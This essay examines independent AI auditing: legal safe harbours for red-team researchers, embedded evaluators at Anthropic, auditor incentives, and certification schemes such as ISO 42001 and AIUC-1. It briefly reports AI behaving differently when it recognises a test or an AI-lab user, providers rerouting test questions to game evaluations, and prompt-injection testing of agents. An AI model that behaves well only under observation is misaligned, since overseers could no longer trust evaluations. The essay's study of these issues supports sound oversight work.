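Customers face a similar problem when a provider advertises one model and secretly runs a cheaper one. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that classifiers trained on models' writing could not distinguish a full model from a compressed version. Asking a model its name is also unreliable, because the provider can program the answer. Word probabilities give stronger evidence, but many providers do not release them. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

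*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses providers that swap models for only some requests. Its method needs only the returned text from the provider, but the auditor must have a copy of the advertised model, so it cannot check a model whose developer keeps the parameters secret. The method must also allow for legitimate differences in settings to avoid flagging honest providers.

### Auditing without permission

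Most of these methods need the company's cooperation. Researchers who lack it must usually open an account like any customer and accept the terms of service, although EU law gives approved researchers a right to some data from large platforms. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that leading AI companies' terms prohibited tests for many of the most sensitive faults, including attempts to get around safeguards. They knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research, but withheld most details to protect the researchers. Their evidence comes largely from their own and their colleagues' experience, so it does not show how common suspensions are.

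The paper describes one case involving Midjourney, which makes an image generator. The artist Reid Southen and the researcher Gary Marcus reported that the generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. Replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars, and the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses. It also added a threat to its terms to recover money from users who knowingly infringed copyright at its expense. Southen is a co-author of the paper, so this is one side's account.

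The other dispute arose in the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. In 2024 OpenAI sought to have the case dismissed, alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. The newspaper was gathering evidence for its lawsuit, unlike a researcher who reports a fault privately, but such a researcher could reasonably fear the same accusation.

US law gives companies two main grounds for suing researchers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers access to a computer without authorisation, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act covers bypassing technical protection for copyrighted works. In 2022 the Department of Justice said prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, however, and testing an AI system for racist answers may not count as security research.

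### Safe harbours and flaw reports

Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow published rules (a legal safe harbour), and to promise reasonable efforts not to penalise those researchers' accounts (a technical safe harbour). In return, researchers would report faults promptly, avoid harming users or looking at private data, and keep details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

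Criminals might pretend to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that legal protection would depend on what a person did, so anyone who broke the rules would lose it. They also argue that the company should not be the only judge of good faith. Account bans are harder to handle because a company often has to decide whether to ban someone while the testing is underway. The paper suggests letting universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance, or creating an independent appeals process. Advance approval could still exclude critics if the company chose only friendly partners. Neither promise would protect researchers from prosecution, and producing some kinds of image is illegal even as a test.

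*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) extended the proposal to what happens after someone finds a flaw. It called for a standard report form, disclosure programmes that accept more than security faults, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. An attack that works on one company's model often works on others, so telling only one company can leave the rest exposed.

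Companies had made little progress on legal protection for auditors by early 2025. When Longpre and colleagues reviewed seven companies in 2024, the existing safe harbours mostly covered traditional security research, and Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith. OpenAI added academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

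In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt. CyberScoop reports that it builds on the Justice Department's policy and extends to unintended AI behaviour. The safe harbour protects researchers only if the company whose systems they are testing has adopted it. It is unclear which leading developers had adopted it, or the flaw-disclosure scheme, by late 2026.

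### Who can evaluate AI independently

Legal protection is of limited use to researchers who cannot afford to run the tests. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, distinguish between deciding what to test and controlling the computers, data, funding and model access that the test requires. They examined 12 projects from 2022 to 2025 that evaluated AI for African languages, users or institutions, and found three patterns:

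- In some projects, African researchers supplied data, translations or test questions while foreign institutions controlled the evaluation.
- In others, African researchers designed the evaluation but could not run or sustain it without resources that someone else controlled. AfroBench, a set of tests for African languages, is an example.
- A third group, including the South African company Lelapa AI, designed and ran its own evaluations but had limited resources to expand or continue them.

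Researchers who controlled the design but not the resources were at most partly independent. Adan and colleagues cite a UN estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have enough computing power. Providers also charge in US dollars, and the same amount of useful output costs more in many African languages.

International testing has a similar division of labour. Adan and colleagues compared the roles of ten government institutes in three joint exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore and the UK, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili and co-authored the report, but there is no record of Kenya running a model. Lack of money does not fully explain this, since most of the other members were from rich countries and some did not control the design either. The EU's AI Office,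 for example, ran tests that others had designed.

The study relies on published documents, so it may have missed work that nobody recorded. It also counts charitable grants as resources that evaluators control, although grants eventually run out. Free credits from an AI company are less secure, because the company can withdraw them before the evaluators test its next model.

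## Cooperation with companies and the auditor's independence

An auditor who wants a company's code, records or staff time usually has to ask for them. The company may gain from agreeing, since it can learn about a fault before its customers do. But an auditor who depends on a company for access, fees or future work has a reason to judge it leniently.

### What cooperation offers

If the vendor of the warehouse company's shortlisting tool agrees to help, the auditor no longer has to infer the tool's behaviour from matched applications. They can rerun every past application, use the change log to find the week women's scores fell, and ask the engineer who made that week's change what it was for. Talking to the engineer may be more useful than reading the files. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician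 who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. He wants auditors to have access to people first.

The vendor can also repair the tool before the auditor publishes, as IBM seems to have begun doing after the *Gender Shades* researchers warned it privately. This protects the next round of applicants, and it matters even more when the fault is a security hole that criminals could use. But the people already harmed may have to wait to hear about the fault.

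A vendor can tell the auditor when the tool changes and invite them back to test it again. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had the nonprofit evaluator METR review several of its risk reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company supplied unredacted drafts and answered questions in writing and in conversation. The reviewers still had to take many answers on trust, and they acknowledged that a determined developer could have gamed the process.

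Later reviews were more critical. In May, METR (2026) wrote that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of a catastrophe through automating research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic had widened METR's access in the months after the May review, so public criticism does not always end such an arrangement.

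### The pymetrics audit

Pymetrics asked job applicants to play short computer games. It trained a model on how a client's successful employees played and favoured applicants who played similarly. Before a client used a model, the company tested it against the four-fifths rule. Computer scientists at Northeastern University then checked this process, and they and the company described the work together in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021).

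Pymetrics gave the researchers its source code and data. They examined whether the fairness test worked as described, whether the models used race or sex directly, and whether a careless or dishonest employee could get around the test. Pymetrics funded the audit through a grant to the university, and the payment did not depend on the result. The researchers could publish what they found, as long as they kept trade secrets out and gave the company time to fix any serious fault. They concluded that the software applied the four-fifths rule as pymetrics claimed.

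Other researchers attacked the funding and shared authorship in their open letter, but the audit's narrow scope was at least as serious a problem. The audit did not establish whether applicants who play the games like a client's existing staff would be good at the job. The four-fifths rule compares groups by race and sex, so a pass offered little assurance to disabled applicants. The contract terms were better than those of many commercial audits and removed the most obvious reasons for the auditors to skew the result, but they could not stop a customer from assuming that a system was fair because it had passed an audit.

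### HireVue's announcement

In January 2021 HireVue announced that ORCAA, a consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, had audited its assessments and found that they "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". HireVue also said it had stopped analysing applicants' faces in video interviews, a practice that had led a privacy group to complain to the US Federal Trade Commission.

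Alex Engler, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, read the audit and thought HireVue had overstated it. In *Independent auditors are struggling to hold AI companies accountable* (2021), he wrote that the audit was narrow and had not examined the facial analysis or the predictions of employees' performance that critics had complained about.

HireVue's non-disclosure agreement made it hard for others to repeat his comparison, whereas anyone can read the pymetrics paper and judge its scope. HireVue's problem was how the company described the audit, and a more thorough audit would not have solved it. A contract could address this by allowing the auditor to publish the report, or at least to correct a client who misrepresents it.

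### Evaluators with desks inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed much closer cooperation in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He called on every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how they are trained. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

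Anthropic already published its own long risk reports, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Under Amodei's proposal, the evaluators could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

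Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains what evaluators miss if they see only the final version of a model shortly before release. A model may do harm inside the company months earlier. Much of the risk depends on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where staff use it. A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but outsiders plainly cannot inspect a company's internal procedures from a public website.

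Chiodo called Amodei's view of what the work requires "extremely naive". He told Krywko that auditors with a badge and a desk go to staff drinks on Friday nights and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Banking offers some support for this worry. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described examiners who had become too deferential to the banks where they worked. One person he interviewed had seen this capture happen within three weeks. Those examiners had the legal powers of a public body behind them, and an evaluator from a nonprofit does not.

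The other main objection was to redaction. Chiodo argued that a company whose first proposal reserves the right to hold things back has already failed on safety. Edwards expected decisions about redaction to be political and commercial rather than technical.

Working inside the company may also affect an auditor's test results. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. When the user seemed to work at an AI lab, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator working from a company laptop would need to rule them out.

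### What has happened since September

Anthropic first chose a commercial partner, the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced on 18 September that Accenture would test Anthropic's models and safeguards, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them.

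Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people got company equipment, a workspace and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions within categories fixed in advance, and it decides what falls into them. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what Anthropic removed.

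The first large test of these terms was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the assessment for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

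The access revealed something that nobody could have learned from outside. In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible.

Chiodo and Edwards were therefore partly right about redaction. The public received METR's conclusions, including some that were awkward for Anthropic, but cannot check most of the reasoning behind them. It is too early to tell whether they were right about friendship, because six people have had desks for less than two months.

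*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) described the September commitment as permanent, but the commitment still depends on the company keeping its word. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support the evaluators' funding, access and independence.

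### How payment and selection bias an auditor

An auditor who wants to be rehired has an incentive to be lenient. This may lead some auditors to lie, but it can also bias honest ones. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002) describe an experiment in which professional auditors judged ambiguous accounts. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30% more likely to approve the accounts than those who imagined working for an outside investor, even though no money changed hands.

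Companies can distort results by choosing which audits to publish, even if every auditor is unbiased. If five auditors independently judge a borderline product and each has an even chance of passing it, the company has a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of getting at least one pass, and it can publish only a favourable report. Over time, lenient auditors also win more business, and strict ones may leave the market or relax their standards.

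This bias is hard to measure in AI audits because nobody knows the correct result to compare them with. Researchers in India found a setting where they could measure it.

### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The scheme had formal safeguards, including a limit on how many years in a row an auditor could work for the same plant, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

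Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator. They took 473 plants in and around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put 233 of them under new rules. The others continued as before. The new rules changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not choose a lenient one.
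- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit. Plants had typically been paying much less.
- Engineers revisited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and measured the same pollutants again. The auditors knew that this could happen.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed more closely with these checks earned more.

The researchers also had engineers take fresh measurements at plants under the old rules, and found that ordinary audits greatly understated pollution. Auditors reported an implausible number of readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the fresh measurements put the figure at 59%.

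Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied with a limit. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules in the same year, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied. The improvement is therefore unlikely to have come from the experiment using more honest people.

In a separate survey at the end, plants under the new rules emitted 0.21 standard deviations less than the other plants. If emissions followed a bell curve, that reduction would move a plant from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile of emissions. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because they had the most to fear from a regulator that now had accurate figures. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment.

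The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it cannot show how much of the improvement would have come from random assignment alone, or from paying auditors through a pool without checking their work.

### How far the result carries over to AI

Companies that commission AI audits often choose and pay their own auditors, which is the problem the experiment set out to correct. Whether the same remedy would work for AI audits depends on what the auditor measures.

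Audits of hiring tools come closest. An impact ratio has a conventional threshold, and a second auditor with the same data should get the same figure. Re-checking could even be easier than in Gujarat, where the smoke disperses after it is measured, because a company can keep an exact copy of the model that was audited. Random assignment of auditors would also be practical, since there are many tools and a fair number of firms able to test them.

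Audits of frontier developers are a much harder case. There is no agreed limit for the risk of losing control of an AI system, and two careful teams may read the same evidence differently. METR and Anthropic said that some of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A re-check could establish that an evaluator had copied a figure correctly, but not that its overall judgement was right. Random assignment also needs a pool of interchangeable auditors. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team, and few organisations could supply such a team.

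Gujarat also had a regulator that received the reports and could punish a plant. Honest AI audits may change little if they go only to the company, or to a public that cannot act on them. The auditors in Gujarat did not need the plants' goodwill to measure a chimney's emissions, whereas an embedded evaluator needs the company's staff to keep talking to them.

The experiment therefore strongly supports changing who picks and pays auditors when their results can be checked, but it is weaker evidence that auditors will report accurately on questions that nobody knows how to re-check.

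### Safeguards and their weak points

The easiest safeguard is for auditors to disclose who paid them, how much, and what other ties they have to the auditee. But *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure can make advice worse. In the experiment, people estimated the value of jars of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. Advisers exaggerated more when they had to reveal this conflict, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

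A cooling-off period stops people from moving straight between an auditor and a company it audits. Under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an accounting firm may not audit a company if one of the company's top executives worked on the company's audit for that firm within the past year. Such a rule makes it harder for a company to reward an auditor with a job. In AI, it would also exclude some of the best-qualified people, since many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them.

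Pooled fees keep an auditor's income from depending on one client's satisfaction. A public body could charge every developer a levy and use it to pay the auditors. Someone would have to set the levy and defend it from companies that wanted it lower. Donations avoid this problem, but then the auditor depends on donors, who may lose interest or have their own views about which risks deserve attention.

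A regulator can keep developers from shopping for a lenient auditor by assigning auditors itself. In a policy framework that The Decoder describes, Anthropic proposes requiring the largest developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and using a rating and assignment system to prevent "evaluator shopping". Paying an evaluator directly creates a financial tie, so the hiring requirement needs either separate funding or a looser definition of financial ties. The regulator also needs enough expertise to tell a good auditor from a bad one.

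An auditor's right to publish prevents the audited company from suppressing a report. The METR assessment shows that the value of this right depends on who controls redactions. An independent referee could settle disputes over redactions, although the company would have to trust one more outsider with its secrets.

None of these measures guarantees that auditors ask a useful question. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital-rights group, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public.

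### A scale for independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading an auditor's independence, which professional codes generally treat as either present or absent. Their proposal covers AI agents, which are systems that use tools and act with little supervision, and audits in which another AI does some of the checking. They give each audit three scores, each from 0 to 3.

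| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the auditor? | The system or its operators review themselves | A second team in the same organisation | A separate organisation that the auditee hires and pays | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access |
| What AI components do they share? | Same model, instructions, tools and hosting | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Different model family, vendor and tools | No shared model, or fixed-rule checks that anyone can repeat |
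| Who could have altered the evidence? | The system, since it wrote its own account | The provider or operator, who controls the logs | Nobody without detection, once outsiders have witnessed the signed record | Nobody without detection, even before that, because secure hardware or a proof vouches for the record |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores. If a regulator appoints the auditor, but the auditor runs the company's own model on the company's description of itself, the scores are 3, 0 and 0, and the grade is 0. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that an average would hide the problem, since a company seeking an undeserved pass needs to exploit only one weakness.

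The score for shared components is the least familiar part. Two copies of a model tend to miss the same faults, so the second adds little. If n automated auditors make correlated mistakes, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between any two. At ρ = 0.5, even an unlimited number of copies are worth only two auditors. In an earlier study, nine AI judges from seven model families carried about two independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44.

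Ghanem and Al-Bander then calculate how likely different audits would be to catch and report a fault that the audited system had missed. They assume that an outside firm using the auditee's own model family would catch 9.9% of such faults and report 90% of those it caught, or 8.9% of the total. An internal team using different models and secure records would report 51.6%, even for the type of fault it was worst at finding. On these assumptions, a company would do better to give its own staff different models than to hire a firm that used the same ones as the company.

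These percentages follow from values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, and nobody has measured them in real audits. The internal team in this example gets an overall grade of 1, yet outperforms an audit that scores 2 on everything, which reports 45.8% at worst. The paper therefore recommends publishing all three scores alongside the grade. The calculations also leave out false alarms and anything that human auditors find on their own.

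METR's work at Anthropic does not fit neatly into the first row of the table. Anthropic does not pay METR, but it invited METR in, and nobody outside the company can enforce METR's access. Anthropic also gave METR free use of AI models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. If those were Anthropic's own models, any check that relied on them alone would score poorly for shared components. Most of the evidence also came from records that Anthropic controls.

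### The dispute over METR's ties

The scale does not cover friendship, marriage or shared beliefs. These ties became the main complaint about METR in September 2026. METR had just taken part in the investigation at OpenAI after the break-in at Hugging Face, and Amodei had named it as an example of an embedded evaluator.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. Critics also objected to METR staff's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and many of whose members prioritize catastrophic risks from AI. Some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing safety and testing groups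 too close to the leading companies.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concluded that METR is not. Gyges quoted METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and Gyges argued that by this standard METR would probably have to withdraw. Gyges added that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

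METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. METR says on its website that it relies mainly on donations, refuses them from employees of frontier developers, and will disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it cannot remove. It does accept large amounts of free model use from AI companies. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could withstand losing any one company's cooperation. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that people from frontier developers are well placed to judge what models can do.

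The reply is strongest on money, the issue to which the evidence from Gujarat applies. An evaluator that developers do not pay can survive without pleasing them. Christiano was appointed to the foundation's board after the investigation, so the investigator was not married to a board member at the time, though the tie would matter if METR assigned the same person to OpenAI again. METR disclosed its social ties, but disclosure does not remove them, and neither side has evidence that they changed a finding. METR's critical reviews of Anthropic show that the ties do not prevent public disagreement, but they do not show whether an evaluator without those ties would have been harsher.

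Replacing METR with a large consultancy would exchange personal ties for commercial ones. Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, and it is now investing heavily alongside the company it will evaluate. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's models. This would avoid auditors who are friendly with the developers, but some observers thought the companies competed too fiercely to agree to it.

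## Commercial audit firms, certificates and standards

Accenture joined a market that already had many sellers. ORCAA, BABL AI and the consulting arm of Eticas are small specialists that examine how a client's system treats people. Holistic AI, a London company, sells audits as well as software for tracking and testing AI systems. The large accounting firms came later. PwC UK (2025) launched "Assurance for AI" in July 2025, and Scottish Financial News' *Demand for AI trust fuels new audit frontier* reports that Deloitte and EY were developing their own services. Bramwell's *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings* reports that KPMG's service includes monitoring how clients' AI agents behave. Some accounting firms also audit large online platforms under EU law. Schellman, which assesses companies' computer security, has moved into certifying how they manage AI.

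Many of these firms sell advice as well as audits. PwC describes its formal assurance as distinct from its advisory work, since a firm that has designed a client's safeguards is badly placed to judge them. The two kinds of work can also need different methods. *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments*, by Hasan, BABL AI founder Shea Brown and colleagues, separates third-party audits from assessments done for a client. The group thought assessments were then the main way to study a system's social effects, because the law on audits was still unsettled.

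### ORCAA's method applied to a hiring tool

ORCAA begins an audit by asking for whom the system could fail. It records the answers in an "Ethical Matrix", a grid adapted from the bioethicist Ben Mepham's work, with the affected groups down one side and their concerns along the top. *Auditing as policy* (O'Neil, 2023) compares the rest of the process to designing an aeroplane's cockpit. The auditor decides which dangers matter, builds a dial to measure each one, and agrees what to do when a dial shows trouble.

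Her example is a hiring tool that gives candidates a "fit score" from 1 to 100 and sorts them into low, medium and high tiers. Managers then choose whom to interview. To check for bias against women, the auditor could compare men's and women's average scores, the share of each sex in each tier, or the share of each sex invited to interview.

The choice matters because the three measures can give different results. Suppose the warehouse company uses such a tool on its next 400 applicants, and many score close to the cut-off for the high tier.

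| | 200 men | 200 women | Women's figure ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fit score | 63 | 61 | 0.97 |
| Placed in the high tier | 80 (40%) | 56 (28%) | 0.70 |
| Invited to interview | 48 (24%) | 42 (21%) | 0.88 |

The average scores look almost equal, and the interview rates pass the four-fifths rule. Only the middle row shows that the tool puts far fewer women in the top tier and that managers have partly made up for it. An auditor who measured only interview rates would pass the tool, but the gap could reappear if managers trusted the tiers more.

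ORCAA also asks whether a legitimate factor explains a gap. Suppose 100 of the men and 40 of the women have a forklift licence, and the tool puts 60% of licence holders and 20% of everyone else in the high tier, whatever their sex. The high tier then has 80 men and 56 women, and licences account for the whole difference. Whether this clears the tool depends on the job. If few of the vacancies involve a forklift, the tool is rejecting women for lacking something they do not need. Statistics cannot settle this, which is one reason O'Neil wants audit teams to include experts in the field concerned as well as statisticians.

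An auditor can't tell from any of the three measures whether the tool rejects well-qualified women, although O'Neil describes the rejection of qualified candidates as a typical worry about hiring tools. To find out, the auditor would need a separate assessment of the rejected candidates, perhaps by asking experienced recruiters to rate a sample of applications without seeing the tool's scores.

The last step is to set rules for how often to measure, what level is acceptable, who receives the results, and what happens after a failure. O'Neil's model for these rules is the settlement over Facebook's housing adverts, which specified a statistical measure of bias and a schedule of targets for reducing it.

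The method suits narrow uses. O'Neil writes that nobody can comprehensively audit ChatGPT or Facebook's news feed, and that an auditor can at best examine one group and one harm at a time, such as teenagers and eating disorders. The method also doesn't measure harms that nobody puts in the matrix.

ORCAA's reports are hard to compare because each has its own list of harms. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) instead proposes a "criterion audit", modelled on financial auditing, in which an outside auditor checks a company against criteria fixed beforehand. Two companies that pass the same audit, or hold the same certificate, have met the same requirements, but those requirements may not cover what is unusual about either product.

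### Certifying how an organisation manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for an organisation's "AI management system", meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards' identical national edition, *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024), requires managers to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibility for it. The organisation must also assess and treat risks, assess its systems' effects on people, keep records, carry out internal audits and correct failures.

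The standard does not set a maximum error rate or a minimum impact ratio. The organisation chooses its own AI objectives, as long as they fit its policy. The vendor of the warehouse tool could therefore test it every year, record an impact ratio of 0.70, draw up a plan to improve it and still qualify for a certificate. TÜV NORD, which sells certification, likewise writes in *ISO 42001 requirements explained* that the standard covers governance and does not specify how an individual AI system should be designed.

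A certificate may also cover less than the whole company. If an organisation is part of a larger entity, the standard applies only to the part within the management system's scope. A company can leave out some of the standard's suggested controls if it justifies this in a statement of applicability. Customers can ask for that statement to see what a certificate covers.

A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, applies to the certifiers and adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems (ISO, 2025). Its topics include conflicts of interest, the knowledge auditors need, how long an audit should take, and when to suspend a certificate. A national accreditation body can check a certifier against these rules, and the certifier then checks the company.

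ISO published 42006, its AI-specific rules for certification bodies, in July 2025. According to the accounting firm Sensiba, the US accreditation body ANAB had granted its first accreditation for ISO 42001 certification in September 2024, so some companies could obtain accredited certificates before those rules were final. These certificates normally last three years, with yearly checks, so a buyer in late 2026 may be looking at one issued before 42006.

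The IEC (2025), which publishes both standards with ISO, calls this certification a third-party activity. The client still chooses and pays the certifier, although accreditation gives an outside body some power over careless certifiers.

### Certifying an AI agent

AIUC-1 is closer to a product test. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched it in 2025 for AI agents. It has more than 50 controls covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, privacy and harm to society. Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1*, describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks once the client has chosen which agents to certify:

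1. AIUC's staff compare the client's policies, documents and technical safeguards with the standard.
2. They help the client to fill the gaps.
3. AIUC attacks the agent in tests, for example by hiding instructions in text the agent will read, or by trying to make it leak data or misuse its tools.
4. An auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the client conforms to the standard.

AIUC then issues the certificate. Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm AIUC accredited as an auditor. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that a certificate lasts 12 months and that the agent must pass new technical tests every quarter to keep it. AIUC also revises the standard quarterly, and in January 2026 it added requirements for agents that speak. Frequent retesting is an advantage over a yearly audit because a vendor may replace an agent's underlying model several times a year. But Mindgard,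 which sells testing software, found no published procedure for handling a certified agent that fails a quarterly test.

The tests draw on more than 5,000 scenarios. Suppose these were a random sample of real attacks and an agent resisted all 5,000. Its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 5,000, or 0.06%, at 95% confidence. The real uncertainty is greater, because many of the scenarios are variations on the same attack and so provide less evidence than 5,000 unrelated ones, and because attackers look for whatever the tests missed.

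In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser raises a more basic problem, which is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified clients. He compares this with credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that lenient certification would cost them money when insured agents caused losses. But Mindgard reports that a partner insurer pays the claims and AIUC earns commission, some of which may depend on losses. AIUC therefore has some reason to be strict, but less than an insurer that paid every claim itself.

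Schellman's chief executive, Desai (2026), writes in *Schellman CEO* that an evaluator's objectivity "deserves scrutiny" if the evaluator helped design the controls under review. AIUC-1 does not easily meet this criterion, because AIUC helps clients fill gaps and then runs the technical tests. The separate auditor reduces the conflict, but the client chooses that auditor, who relies on AIUC's test results. ISO/IEC 17021-1 prohibits certifiers from consulting for clients on the management systems they certify.

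### The pairing with SOC 2

In a SOC 2 examination, a licensed accountant checks an organisation's controls over its information systems, such as limits on who can access customers' data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over several months.

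In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and its quarterly retests. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the two organizations call it the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. The two parts complement each other. SOC 2 does not test whether someone can trick an AI agent, and good passwords do not stop an agent from obeying a malicious email. But even an agent that resists every attack is unsafe if a former employee can log in and change its instructions.

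"Comprehensive" is too strong, though, because the vendor decides which agent to submit and AIUC-1 does not define "agent". Zeltser also warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society controls. The SOC 2 half of the package may change too, as the AICPA is consulting on revised criteria until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

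### What a buyer or citizen may infer

| Document | Reasonable inference | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The part of the organisation named in it has procedures for managing AI, and a certifier has checked them | Whether any particular model is accurate, fair or safe |
| Accreditation that applies ISO/IEC 42006 | Another body has checked the certifier's competence and impartiality | Whether the certifier judged this client correctly |
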